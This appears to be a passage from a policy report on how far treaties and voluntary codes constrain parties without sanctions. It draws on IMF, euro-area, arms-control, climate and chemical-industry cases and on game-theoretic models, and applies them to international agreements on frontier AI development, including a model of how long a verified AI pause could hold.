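In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins argue that treaties both screen and constrain governments. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, they will deter governments that don't intend to keep it, and restrain those that sign when they are later tempted to break it. A government may also improve its conduct before signing because it knows it is about to sign, in which case some of that improvement is an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also found that most of the gap between the two estimates came from modelling choices other than the selection correction, such as how to treat the passage of time. When they reran von Stein's model without the correction, the estimated first-year effect rose from 10 points to 14.

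Simmons and Hopkins then compared each country that signed with a similar country that had not, matching them on their record of restrictions, their openness to foreign capital, their membership of the GATT and many other characteristics. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they could use. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments. But matching works only on measured characteristics, so it can't fully answer von Stein's objection, as Simmons and Hopkins accept.

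Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, allowed for unmeasured differences with fewer assumptions about their statistical form. They concluded that both sides had been right. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points on average among countries that signed, and the effect lasted around a decade. Countries that had not signed would have had to change more, by about 10 percentage points, which is the pattern screening would produce.

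| Comparison | How it allows for selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | Not at all | 50 points |
| Simmons | Adjusts for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein | Models unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
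| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models unmeasured differences more flexibly | 6 points for signatories, lasting about a decade |

These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the 24-point figure has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points, which includes all the smaller non-zero estimates in the table. Most of the evidence fits a real but modest effect, and nearly everyone who has worked on the data agrees that the raw gap of 50 points greatly overstates it.

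Conduct at entry is also unusually good. Countries were less likely to restrict payments in the year they signed than at any other time, because the IMF rarely let them sign with restrictions in place. The share with restrictions rose somewhat about two years later. Forecasts based on a party's conduct when it qualified will therefore tend to be too optimistic.

Von Stein suspected that a signature does little to restrain a country once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. A change of government is one example. Warren, a political scientist, and co-authors found that shifts in the executive's politics, to the left or the right, affect compliance with commitments of this kind.

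The IMF could look at several years of a country's conduct before encouraging it to accept Article VIII. To join the Seoul commitments on frontier AI, companies only had to agree to a text. That requirement screens out hardly anyone, so outsiders can infer less about later conduct from a company's signature than from a country's acceptance of Article VIII.

### Qualifying for the euro

The euro area combined a demanding entry test with weak sanctions afterwards. Under the Maastricht Treaty, which came into force in 1993, a country adopting the euro was supposed to have an annual government deficit of no more than 3% of GDP and government debt of no more than 60%. The treaty also set tests for inflation, interest rates and exchange-rate stability. A country above the debt limit could still qualify if its debt was falling towards 60% at a satisfactory pace.

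When EU leaders chose the first eleven members of the euro in May 1998, all eleven had reported deficits of 3% or less for the previous year. Some had used one-off measures to get there. Italy levied a special tax and later refunded part of it, and France booked a large payment from France Télécom in exchange for taking over the company's pension obligations. Eight of the eleven were above the debt limit, and Belgium and Italy had about twice the permitted debt. EU leaders used the room for judgement in the treaty to admit them anyway, so the debt limit kept nobody out. Governments did have to meet the deficit limit, but in practice they had to meet it only once.

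Greece failed to qualify for the euro in 1998 and joined in 2001, after reporting a deficit of less than 2% for 1999. The entry test relied on figures from Greece itself, which had a strong incentive to pass. In 2004 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, revised the 1999 figure to 3.4%, which was over the limit. By then Greece had been using the euro for almost four years, and the revision did not affect its membership. In October 2009 a new Greek government put that year's deficit at more than three times the official forecast from the spring.

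Even so, governments did change their behaviour while they were trying to join the euro. *International oversight of fiscal discipline* (Franchino, 2024) cites research showing that countries expected to adopt the euro ran lower deficits in the two years before it began in 1999. It also cites work which found that governments were again running larger deficits around elections after that date. This fits the three-choice model in the previous section, since nobody could take membership away after entry.

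### Enforcing the limits on members

The EU did have a procedure for members that went over the limits. Since 1994, governments have reported their deficits and debts twice a year to the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the Commission considers a deficit excessive, it asks the Council, in this case the member states' finance ministers, to confirm this, recommend corrections and set a deadline. If the government does too little, the Council can step up the pressure, ending in fines for countries that use the euro. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added timetables for these steps and amounts for the fines.

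According to Franchino, the Council found excessive deficits 52 times between 1994 and 2019, and only Estonia and Luxembourg avoided such a finding. Procedures lasted four years on average, and Spain's lasted ten. Fifty-two procedures averaging four years come to about 208 years, a little over a third of the countries' combined total of roughly 580 years of EU membership. This is only a rough measure of non-compliance, because a procedure can remain open after the deficit falls below 3%. The Council never fined a country for its deficit in that period.

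The first serious test came in November 2003, when France and Germany had exceeded 3% and the Commission asked the Council to move both a step closer to sanctions. Germany had pressed for the Pact in the 1990s. Too few ministers supported the Commission, and the Council put both procedures on hold. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled that decision because the Council had departed from the rules, but it could not make ministers vote for the next step. Beetsma and Debrun (2005), in *The New Stability and Growth Pact*, quote the Court's view that responsibility for budgetary discipline "lies essentially with the Council". The ministers deciding on a breach therefore represented governments that might soon want leniency themselves, just as IMF members did.

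In 2005 the member states loosened the Pact and gave the Commission and Council more discretion. Beetsma and Debrun set out an economic case for this in a model. A government that may lose the next election borrows too much, because it gives too little weight to its successor's ability to spend. A penalty on deficits reduces the borrowing, but it also discourages useful spending whose benefits come later, such as compensation for people who lose from an economic reform. Waiving the penalty for that kind of spending can therefore leave the country better off.

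The waiver is a problem when outsiders can't tell useful spending from waste, because a government can then present waste as useful spending. In Beetsma and Debrun's model, unlimited waivers do harm in this case, but waivers for small overruns still help. They concluded that the 2005 reform was right to allow more judgement but set no clear limit on what counts as an excuse. The reform also did little to strengthen enforcement, although in their model more judgement requires stricter penalties. AI safety frameworks have a similar problem when a company justifies a relaxed threshold by citing safeguards that outsiders can't inspect.

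After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU tightened the rules again. Under the Six Pack, a set of laws that took effect in December 2011, ministers no longer had to approve a fine proposed by the Commission, which would stand unless a qualified majority of them voted against it. The laws also gave real force to the debt limit and introduced fines for misreporting statistics. Further measures, the Two Pack and the Fiscal Compact, added balanced-budget rules in national law and earlier checks on draft budgets. In *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions and the Problem of Outdated Commitments*, Diessner and Genschel (2025) describe the regime as tougher "at least on paper".

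In July 2016, the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits, which exposed each to a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP. The Commission then recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed in August. The new voting rule made it hard for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission still had to propose one.

### Fines for false figures

The EU fined two members under the 2011 laws, both for misreporting. Spain had to pay about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts. Austria had to pay about €27 million in 2018 over misreported debt in the province of Salzburg. Spain challenged its fine, and the Court of Justice upheld it.

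Several things made these cases easier to punish than an excessive deficit. Investigators could use documents to show that the figures were wrong and that officials were at fault, whereas a government with a large deficit can nearly always blame a recession. The fines were small and did not depend on a view of how much a country should spend. A large fine for a deficit also makes the deficit worse, which is one reason Franchino gives for why such sanctions could be counterproductive. Ministers who expected their own country's deficit to exceed 3% at some point had little reason to protect a government that had falsified its accounts.

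For frontier AI, this suggests that parties might accept penalties for false reports well before they accept penalties for crossing a threshold. These would still be worth having, because every other form of pressure depends on accurate information. But they would not penalise the conduct itself, just as these fines did not apply to a country that reported a deficit of 6% honestly and on time.

### What oversight achieved without deficit fines

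Franchino argues that the procedure had some effect even without sanctions. He studied EU members from 1994 to 2019 and found that governments under the procedure while drafting their budgets reduced their deficits by around 0.56% of GDP. The effect was strongest after four to five years, and financial assistance to countries in trouble did not explain it. He also cites a study of the years 1999 to 2016 in which a recommendation to improve the budget balance by 1% of GDP was associated with an improvement of about half that.

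He offers two explanations. The first is that a formal finding by other countries' finance ministers gives opposition parties and newspapers a reason to accuse the government of mismanagement, and voters may listen. The second is that finance ministers know reckless borrowing elsewhere in the union could hurt their own country, and they can use the Council's criticism in arguments with colleagues who want to spend more. Both explanations fit the managerial view that scrutiny and persuasion matter.

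The size of the effect fits that view less well. A country with a deficit of 5% would cut it to about 4.4%, which is still a clear breach. The estimate is also somewhat uncertain, because countries enter the procedure when their deficits are unusually high, and some would have cut them anyway. Franchino addresses this by comparing countries with identical histories under the procedure, though that can't rule out every other difference between them.

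The EU fiscal rules in force since April 2024 tailor oversight more closely to each country. The limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt remain, but each government now agrees a spending path with the EU for four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. Countries with high debt must reduce it at a minimum rate. Fines are smaller, at up to 0.05% of GDP for every six months without effective action, in the hope that the EU will be more willing to impose them. In July 2024 the Council opened excessive deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy.

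### Where the comparison with the euro breaks down

Euro area members have no legal way to expel one another, and leaving would be extremely disruptive. Diessner and Genschel write that no government seriously considered leaving or breaking up the currency during the crisis, apart from parts of the Greek and German administrations in 2015. Since the EU could not threaten members with exclusion after entry, the euro's record can't show that such a threat would fail. Parties to an AI agreement could make membership easier to lose, for example by sharing security information or access to chips only with members in good standing.

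In other respects euro members were under more pressure than AI developers are. They shared a court whose rulings bound them, and they reported to a statistical office with common accounting standards, while developers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. They also had to borrow on bond markets, where lenders can raise a government's interest costs without a vote in the Council. But this pressure was erratic. For most of the 2000s lenders charged Greece little more than Germany, then raised its rates steeply once the crisis had started. An AI company's investors may exert even less pressure, since they could well prefer a faster release to a safer one.

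The euro crisis also showed that keeping a commitment can do harm. The Maastricht Treaty prohibited members from taking on each other's debts and the European Central Bank from financing governments directly. These rules were meant to prevent reckless borrowing, but when several countries came close to default, they hindered a rescue that could protect the other members. Diessner and Genschel distinguish two ways to loosen such a commitment. The parties can renegotiate it openly, or an institution with the power to interpret it can quietly relax it. Governments often prefer the second because it avoids a public argument and lets them blame the institution. During the crisis, creditor and debtor countries could not agree on new terms, and the central bank did much of the relaxing. AI companies have no such institution above them and interpret their own safety frameworks.

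## When repeated dealings can hold an agreement together

EU finance ministers could impose fines but hardly ever did. But parties can punish a breach without fines, by no longer keeping their own side of the agreement. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach, with no outside enforcer. If commitments on frontier AI worked this way, they would not need a penalty clause.

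Repeated dealings have held some arms agreements together. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, says each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone because shooting one down would put its own at risk. He also describes the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as self-enforcing. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so it needed no inspections. Either side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could then do the same.

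### How patient the parties must be

Suppose two AI powers agree to hold back some kind of development, and each decides in every period whether to comply. In each period a party receives

- T if it secretly advances while the other holds back
- M if both hold back
- R if both race

where T is greater than M and M is greater than R. The other party discovers a breach after k periods and then races for good. Each party values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, where d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

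A party that always complies receives M in every period, which is worth M/(1 − d) in total. A party that breaches receives T for k periods and R in every period after that, which is worth

[T(1 − dᵏ) + R dᵏ]/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as breaching if M ≥ T − dᵏ(T − R), which rearranges to

dᵏ ≥ (T − M)/(T − R)

A party that breaches the agreement gains T − M in each period before discovery, and its payoff falls by T − R once the other side responds. With T = 5, M = 3 and R = 1, the fraction (T − M)/(T − R) is 0.5. If a secret breach were worth 9 instead of 5, the fraction would be 0.75.

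| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest d for compliance if T = 5 | Lowest d for compliance if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Slow discovery of breaches can therefore ruin an agreement between parties that would otherwise keep it. The discount factor depends on a party's patience and on how likely it thinks the dealings are to continue. If a government discounts next year's benefits by 5% and sees a 20% chance each year that an election or a technical breakthrough will end the agreement, its d is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. With T = 5, it will comply if breaches are discovered within two years, but not if discovery takes three.

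Fearon derives the same condition for continuous time and uses it to show why lopsided agreements are fragile. Suppose an agreement gave one party 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each, and a violation took one period to discover. The party with 4 would need a d of only 0.25 to comply, while the party with 2 would need 0.75. The party with 2 might comply at a lower d if having no agreement would be especially bad for it, which is why weaker states accept worse terms.

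The delay before discovery also explains why Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, considers compliance arguably harder to secure than participation. When a country stays out of a climate agreement, the members respond by doing less. A country that joins and then breaches can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. In one of his examples, m countries each contribute an amount x, and they all stop for good if anyone contributes less. The largest contribution that they can sustain is

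x = 2dc(m − 1)/b

where c is the value to a country of one unit contributed by another member, and b determines how fast the cost of contributing rises. Members can sustain larger contributions if they are more patient or have more partners whose help they would lose. But this relies on every member giving up on the agreement permanently after one breach, which is a lot to believe.

### When the injured party would rather forgive

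In the two-party example, permanent retaliation leaves the injured party with 1 in each period, when it could have 3 by forgiving the breach and resuming cooperation. If the other party expects to be forgiven, the threat of retaliation does not deter it. Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would still want to carry out the punishment after a breach.

One solution is to choose a punishment that benefits the injured party. Suppose a party caught breaching must hold back for one period while the other advances, after which both hold back again. The injured party receives 5 in that period, so it has no reason to forgive early. If the offender receives 0, it gains 2 by breaching and loses 3 one period later. It will comply from the start if 3d ≥ 2, so d must be at least 0.67 instead of 0.50. This threat is believable but milder than permanent racing, so it works only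 on more patient parties.

A government is very unlikely to accept this punishment in frontier AI, because it would have to hold back its own development while its rival pulled ahead. If developing the technology is itself dangerous, the punishment would also add to the danger. Extra inspections or a temporary loss of access to advanced chips would hurt the offender without increasing that danger.

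Forgiveness becomes a bigger problem as membership grows, since a large group loses a lot by abandoning cooperation over one member's breach. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no third party can enforce, and in one of his two models he required them to survive renegotiation. He found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, then proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, the limit can be below three or at least 200. An agreement between the United States and China would have the fewest members possible, but Barrett's result doesn't guarantee that two is few enough for AI.

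Permanent retaliation also works badly when evidence of a breach is unreliable. If a false alarm has a 5% chance of ending the agreement each year, two parties that never cheat have only a 60% chance of still cooperating after ten years. Parties to a real agreement would want to investigate first and respond in stages. But each month of investigation gives an actual offender more time, which has the same effect as a larger k.

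### What a reputation can protect

A party with a bad reputation loses dealings with everyone else, in addition to facing retaliation from the injured party. Suppose that once a breach becomes known, other governments and customers withdraw business worth 2 in each period. The offender then receives 1 − 2 = −1 per period, and the fraction in the condition falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If discovery takes four periods, the party needs a d of 0.76 instead of 0.84.

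Reputation protects modest promises better than ambitious ones. In the example from Barro and Gordon's model of a central bank, the bank gains 2 by breaking a promise of zero inflation. If the public then expects high inflation for one period before trusting the bank again, the bank loses 2 in that later period, so any discounting makes the breach worthwhile. If the bank had promised inflation of 0.5, it would gain only 1.125 by breaking the promise and lose 1.875 in the next period, so it would keep the promise at any d of 0.60 or more. Reputation likewise protects modest thresholds in a company's safety framework better than ambitious ones.

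Outsiders also have to agree that a breach has happened, which is difficult when a company loosens a threshold openly, as the Seoul text allows. Even if they agree, they may not act. A government that relies on a company's models for its own defence is unlikely to stop buying them over a late safety report.

Reputation may give developers the least reason to keep a promise when the promise matters most. A developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead of its rivals will need other people's trust less afterwards, so the loss of future business does less to deter it from breaking its word.

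### A long future makes bargaining harder

The condition for compliance implies that governments are more likely to keep an agreement if they expect their dealings to last. Fearon argues that the same expectation also makes an agreement harder to reach. States usually disagree about the terms, and if they expect the agreement to last, the terms matter more and each side has a stronger reason to hold out for better ones.

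In his model, two states must choose between two possible agreements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first state gets x from the agreement it prefers and y from the other one, and the second state's preferences are the reverse. Each waits for the other to give in, and while they wait they bear costs of c₁ and c₂ from having no agreement. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

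where r is the rate at which they discount the future. In an example where x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10% a year, the average wait is one year. If r were 2%, it would be five years. As r approaches zero, the wait becomes endless. Agreements that will matter only briefly tend to come sooner, because there is less to gain by holding out.

The result depends on there being only two possible agreements. Real negotiators can compromise between them, and Fearon accepts that the theory then gives no clear answer. But he still finds the pattern in the early Cold War. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, argued in 1955 against giving up the American lead in arms production, on the grounds that the Soviet economy could not keep up forever. Both governments expected to face each other for decades, which gave Dulles a reason to continue the costly arms race while he waited for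 better terms.

Fearon also warns against judging how much enforcement matters from the negotiations that take place. States bargain seriously only if they think they could enforce the result. Otherwise, he expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The US–China arrangement of September 2026, with its undefined "incidents", looks like one of these vague agreements, although governments sincerely working out how to monitor each other might begin in the same way.

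A long future can lead to conflict as well as delay an agreement. Tingley, a political scientist, studied bargaining between two sides when one expects to grow stronger. That side cannot credibly promise not to use its added strength later, which gives the other side a reason to fight now. The more the other side values the future, the stronger that reason is. This is a concern in AI, where a country that is ahead today may expect its rival to have far more computing power in a few years.

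### How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a model to ask whether two rivals would keep to a pause in frontier AI development if each could secretly break it. He starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which the United States and China pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

In Gan's main example, the leading country is six months ahead of the follower. Both are due to stop trying to make their models more capable for 36 months while continuing their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The response window is the time after a secret breach within which the other party must discover it to respond effectively. Here it is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the restart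 time at zero.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month, it catches a halted leader in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

where ln is the natural logarithm. There is less left to copy as the gap closes, so the follower slows down and needs longer than the original lead. Gan's full model lets research speed up over time, and he chooses its inputs so that the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause.

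The payoffs for each country, in invented units, are 3.2 for an advance that its rival never answers, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Let p be the chance that inspectors discover a breach within the response window. A breach then pays 1.0 with probability p and 3.2 otherwise, so a country prefers to comply if

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

The same fraction, (T − M)/(T − R), determines how patient a party must be in the repeated game and how likely discovery must be in Gan's model.

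Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect an ongoing breach. Over a window of w months, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required intensity. With a 12-month window, the required intensity is 0.032 a month, at which inspectors would take about 31 months on average to detect a breach.

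Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from a pause compared with a race. Monitoring at intensity m reduces that gain by 27m, so a country will refuse any intensity above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Since m must also be at least 0.383/w, the agreement works only while the window w is at least 6.9 months.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it and takes less time to catch up. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how much time is left.

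| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (detections a month) | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

At month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs as much as either country will pay. After that, more monitoring would still deter a breach, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

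This kind of deterrence makes a breach a bad bet on average, but at the minimum monitoring intensity a breach would still succeed 68% of the time. Even at the highest intensity the countries would accept, a breach on the first day would have a 51% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring. A government that could not tolerate even one successful breach would want far more protection than this agreement provides.

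### What moves the date

Gan tests several changes to the example.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
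| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In the example, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking the agreement becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring. They can then manage with a window of 5.4 months.

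By 31.8 months, less time remains in the 36-month pause than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader will restart on schedule before a breach can succeed. Gan's payoffs no longer describe the situation from then on, so the figure does not mean that deterrence fails then.

The calibration is illustrative: Gan did not estimate the payoffs or the monitoring cost from evidence, and he took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The direction of each change is more useful, particularly the finding that a growing stock of chips shortens the response window. That finding depends on far fewer assumptions than the dates do, though it does require computing power to keep growing. An agreement that also limited new chips would make the window shrink more slowly, but the limit would depend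 on accurate compute reporting, which has its own difficulties.

### What counts as a decisive lead

Gan treats a breach as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may be too pessimistic. In his simulation, a follower that advances from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. If only the final stage matters, the breach achieves nothing decisive. The example therefore applies best if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack or to extract concessions.

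But a breach could do more damage than either model allows. The repeated game assumes that an offender's payoff drops to R after discovery. If a secret advance still left the offender with at least M, the fraction (T − M)/(T − R), with the new payoff in place of R, would be 1 or more, and no amount of patience would be enough to make it comply. Fearon notes this danger in civil wars, where a faction that takes power can use a single breach to weaken its opponents permanently, so that they can no longer retaliate. If AI could give one country an advantage like that, repeated dealings would not restrain it, because later dealings would not be between equals.

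When two countries have equal models and equal computing power, any secret advance puts the offender ahead immediately and leaves the other little time to respond. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. If six months is enough, the pause can never hold at the baseline cost of monitoring, but if it takes 12 months, the pause can hold until month 12.4.

### Whether a government would really retaliate

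When the leader discovers a breach in Gan's example, it prefers to restart because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting 0.6. That preference depends on the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, which Gan puts at 40%. If that chance rose above about 53% and nothing else changed, the leader would do better to wait, and its threat to restart would no longer be believable. A government that greatly fears a race gains the most from a pause, but for the same reason its rival may doubt that it would retaliate.

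Gan reports an extreme case of this. The scenario behind his model is much more dangerous than his main example, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level of risk, nothing deters a breach at the start of the pause, because a threat to race in response isn't credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4.

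Climate agreements can have a similar weakness. Harstad finds that investing in clean energy usually reduces a country's temptation to break its promises. But a country with plenty of clean energy would also not want to raise its emissions to punish another country's breach. The best self-enforcing agreement may therefore require countries to invest less than would otherwise be ideal. That remedy is unsuitable for an AI pause, because holding back safety research to keep the threat of retaliation believable would make both the pause and any later race more dangerous.

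### More than two players, and changing stakes

Both models have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. A third country outside the pause could catch up with both members without breaking any agreement, and each member might then want to restart even though the other had complied. A conditional commitment could name the outsiders whose conduct would release the members, but adding conditions also gives members more excuses to leave. Within each country, several companies would have to stop at once. A government could comply in good faith while one of its companies did not, and the other government might be unable to tell this from deliberate cheating by the government itself.

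The payoffs may not stay fixed either. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that governments will keep revising how important they think AI is, and that each revision will reopen whatever they had agreed. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about products and nearly failed once politicians saw AI as a major economic issue. T could therefore rise sharply between signing an agreement and carrying it out. It could also fall if an accident convinced both governments that racing was more dangerous than they had thought.

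Leicht also considers verification politically unacceptable for both the United States and China, because inspectors would need access to closely guarded secrets. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out this security risk. If including it raised the cost of monitoring by about 75%, the pause in his example could not hold even at the start. Fear of spying also blocked nuclear inspections. Fearon recounts that when an American envoy promised that inspectors would not spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Satellites later let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory, and a method of checking AI computing that revealed equally little would remove much of Leicht's objection.

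Even when every condition for a lasting pause is met, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If a government expects its rival to race regardless, its payoff is 1.0 from racing and less from pausing, so it races too. In the repeated game, two parties that expect the worst of each other will likewise race in every period, however patient they are. Gan's result therefore shows that a pause is possible under certain conditions, not that governments would choose it. His model covers a single round of decisions, but he suggests that regular renewals could make cooperation easier, while false alarms and evidence that only one side can see could make it harder. A pause could collapse if one government came to believe that the other had started racing again, even while both were complying and the payoffs still favoured pausing.

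## What treaties, industry codes and experiments show about rules without sanctions

The models of repeated dealings show that an agreement without a penalty clause could hold, but not that real parties keep such agreements. Evidence on whether they do comes from countries that joined treaties, companies that joined voluntary codes, and students who played games for money in a laboratory.

### What 53 treaties achieved

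*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of 82 of them. The studies used different comparison groups and measured different outcomes, such as trade, migration or child labour, so the researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic indicates how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and a very large study can give a tiny effect a high score. The survey is therefore better at showing whether a kind of treaty worked than how large its effect was.

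Only trade and finance agreements consistently did what they were supposed to do. The counts of treaties with enforcement come from Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

| Subject | Treaties studied | Treaties with enforcement | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent progress towards their aims |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
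| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect |

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

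That advice is stronger than the evidence for it. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had enforcement, and both were about the environment. Two treaties are too few to show whether enforcement made the difference or something else they had in common. States also choose whether to accept enforcement, so there may be a selection effect.

The trade results suggest that rules don't always need sanctions. Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. A likely reason is that countries can retaliate on their own, by raising tariffs again if a trade partner does. Trade agreements also create exporters in each country who lose money if their government breaks the rules and will lobby against it. A human rights treaty creates no such lobby and offers no similar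 way to retaliate, because a government can't punish another's abuses by mistreating its own citizens.

Some treaties seemed to do harm. Countries that ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child later had worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards. In the three-choice model, these governments gain the value of membership without complying. But the convention may not have caused the decline, since governments about to become more repressive could have had their own reasons to sign.

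Effects also tended to be larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the negotiations themselves influence governments, through press attention and contact between officials. The pattern could also arise because effects fade, or because governments change their conduct in preparation for signing, as they did before accepting the IMF's rule on payments. The survey compares different studies at different stages rather than following the same treaties over time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

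The survey left out treaties between only two countries, so it omits most of the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow and anything resembling a pact between the United States and China. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to work better. Poirier thinks this could be because their members were more committed or already agreed with one another.

### Leaving Kyoto, and staying in Montreal

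Canada's experience with the Kyoto Protocol shows how little a penalty matters if a party can leave before it applies. Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 6% below their 1990 level over 2008–2012. By 2009 they were about 17% above the 1990 level.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added, and could no longer sell emission permits. But countries still had to negotiate their targets for the next period, so a country that had missed its target could ask for a looser one to cancel out these penalties. It could also withdraw on a year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone had formally assessed whether it had met its target. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, said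 that buying enough permits to comply would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

Several causes of drift were present at once in Canada. A Liberal government had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but the Conservatives, who had opposed it, took office in 2006. By then Canada had put off the necessary cuts for years, which made the target very hard to meet. Its largest trading partner, the United States, had never joined the protocol.

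The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, made it costly to stay out. Members agreed to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. Countries outside the agreement lost access to most of the world market, and the market left to them shrank with every new member. The protocol also set up a fund to help poorer countries change to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

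That figure overstates the treaty's effect, since Downs and colleagues found that most of the early cuts came before countries had ratified it. The ban on trade with non-members rewarded countries for joining, not for complying, but members could also restrict trade with a party that fell behind. When Russia could not meet its deadline in the mid-1990s, they limited its exports of the chemicals and made financial help depend on its progress.

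The protocol has also brought a country back into compliance without trade sanctions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used in insulating foam, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Instruments far outside China could detect the gas, the government had already accepted the ban, and good substitutes made complying fairly cheap.

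### The chemical industry's code

The best-known test of a voluntary code for companies concerns Responsible Care, which the main US chemical trade association started in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s.

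Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have goals and procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company could in principle satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study.

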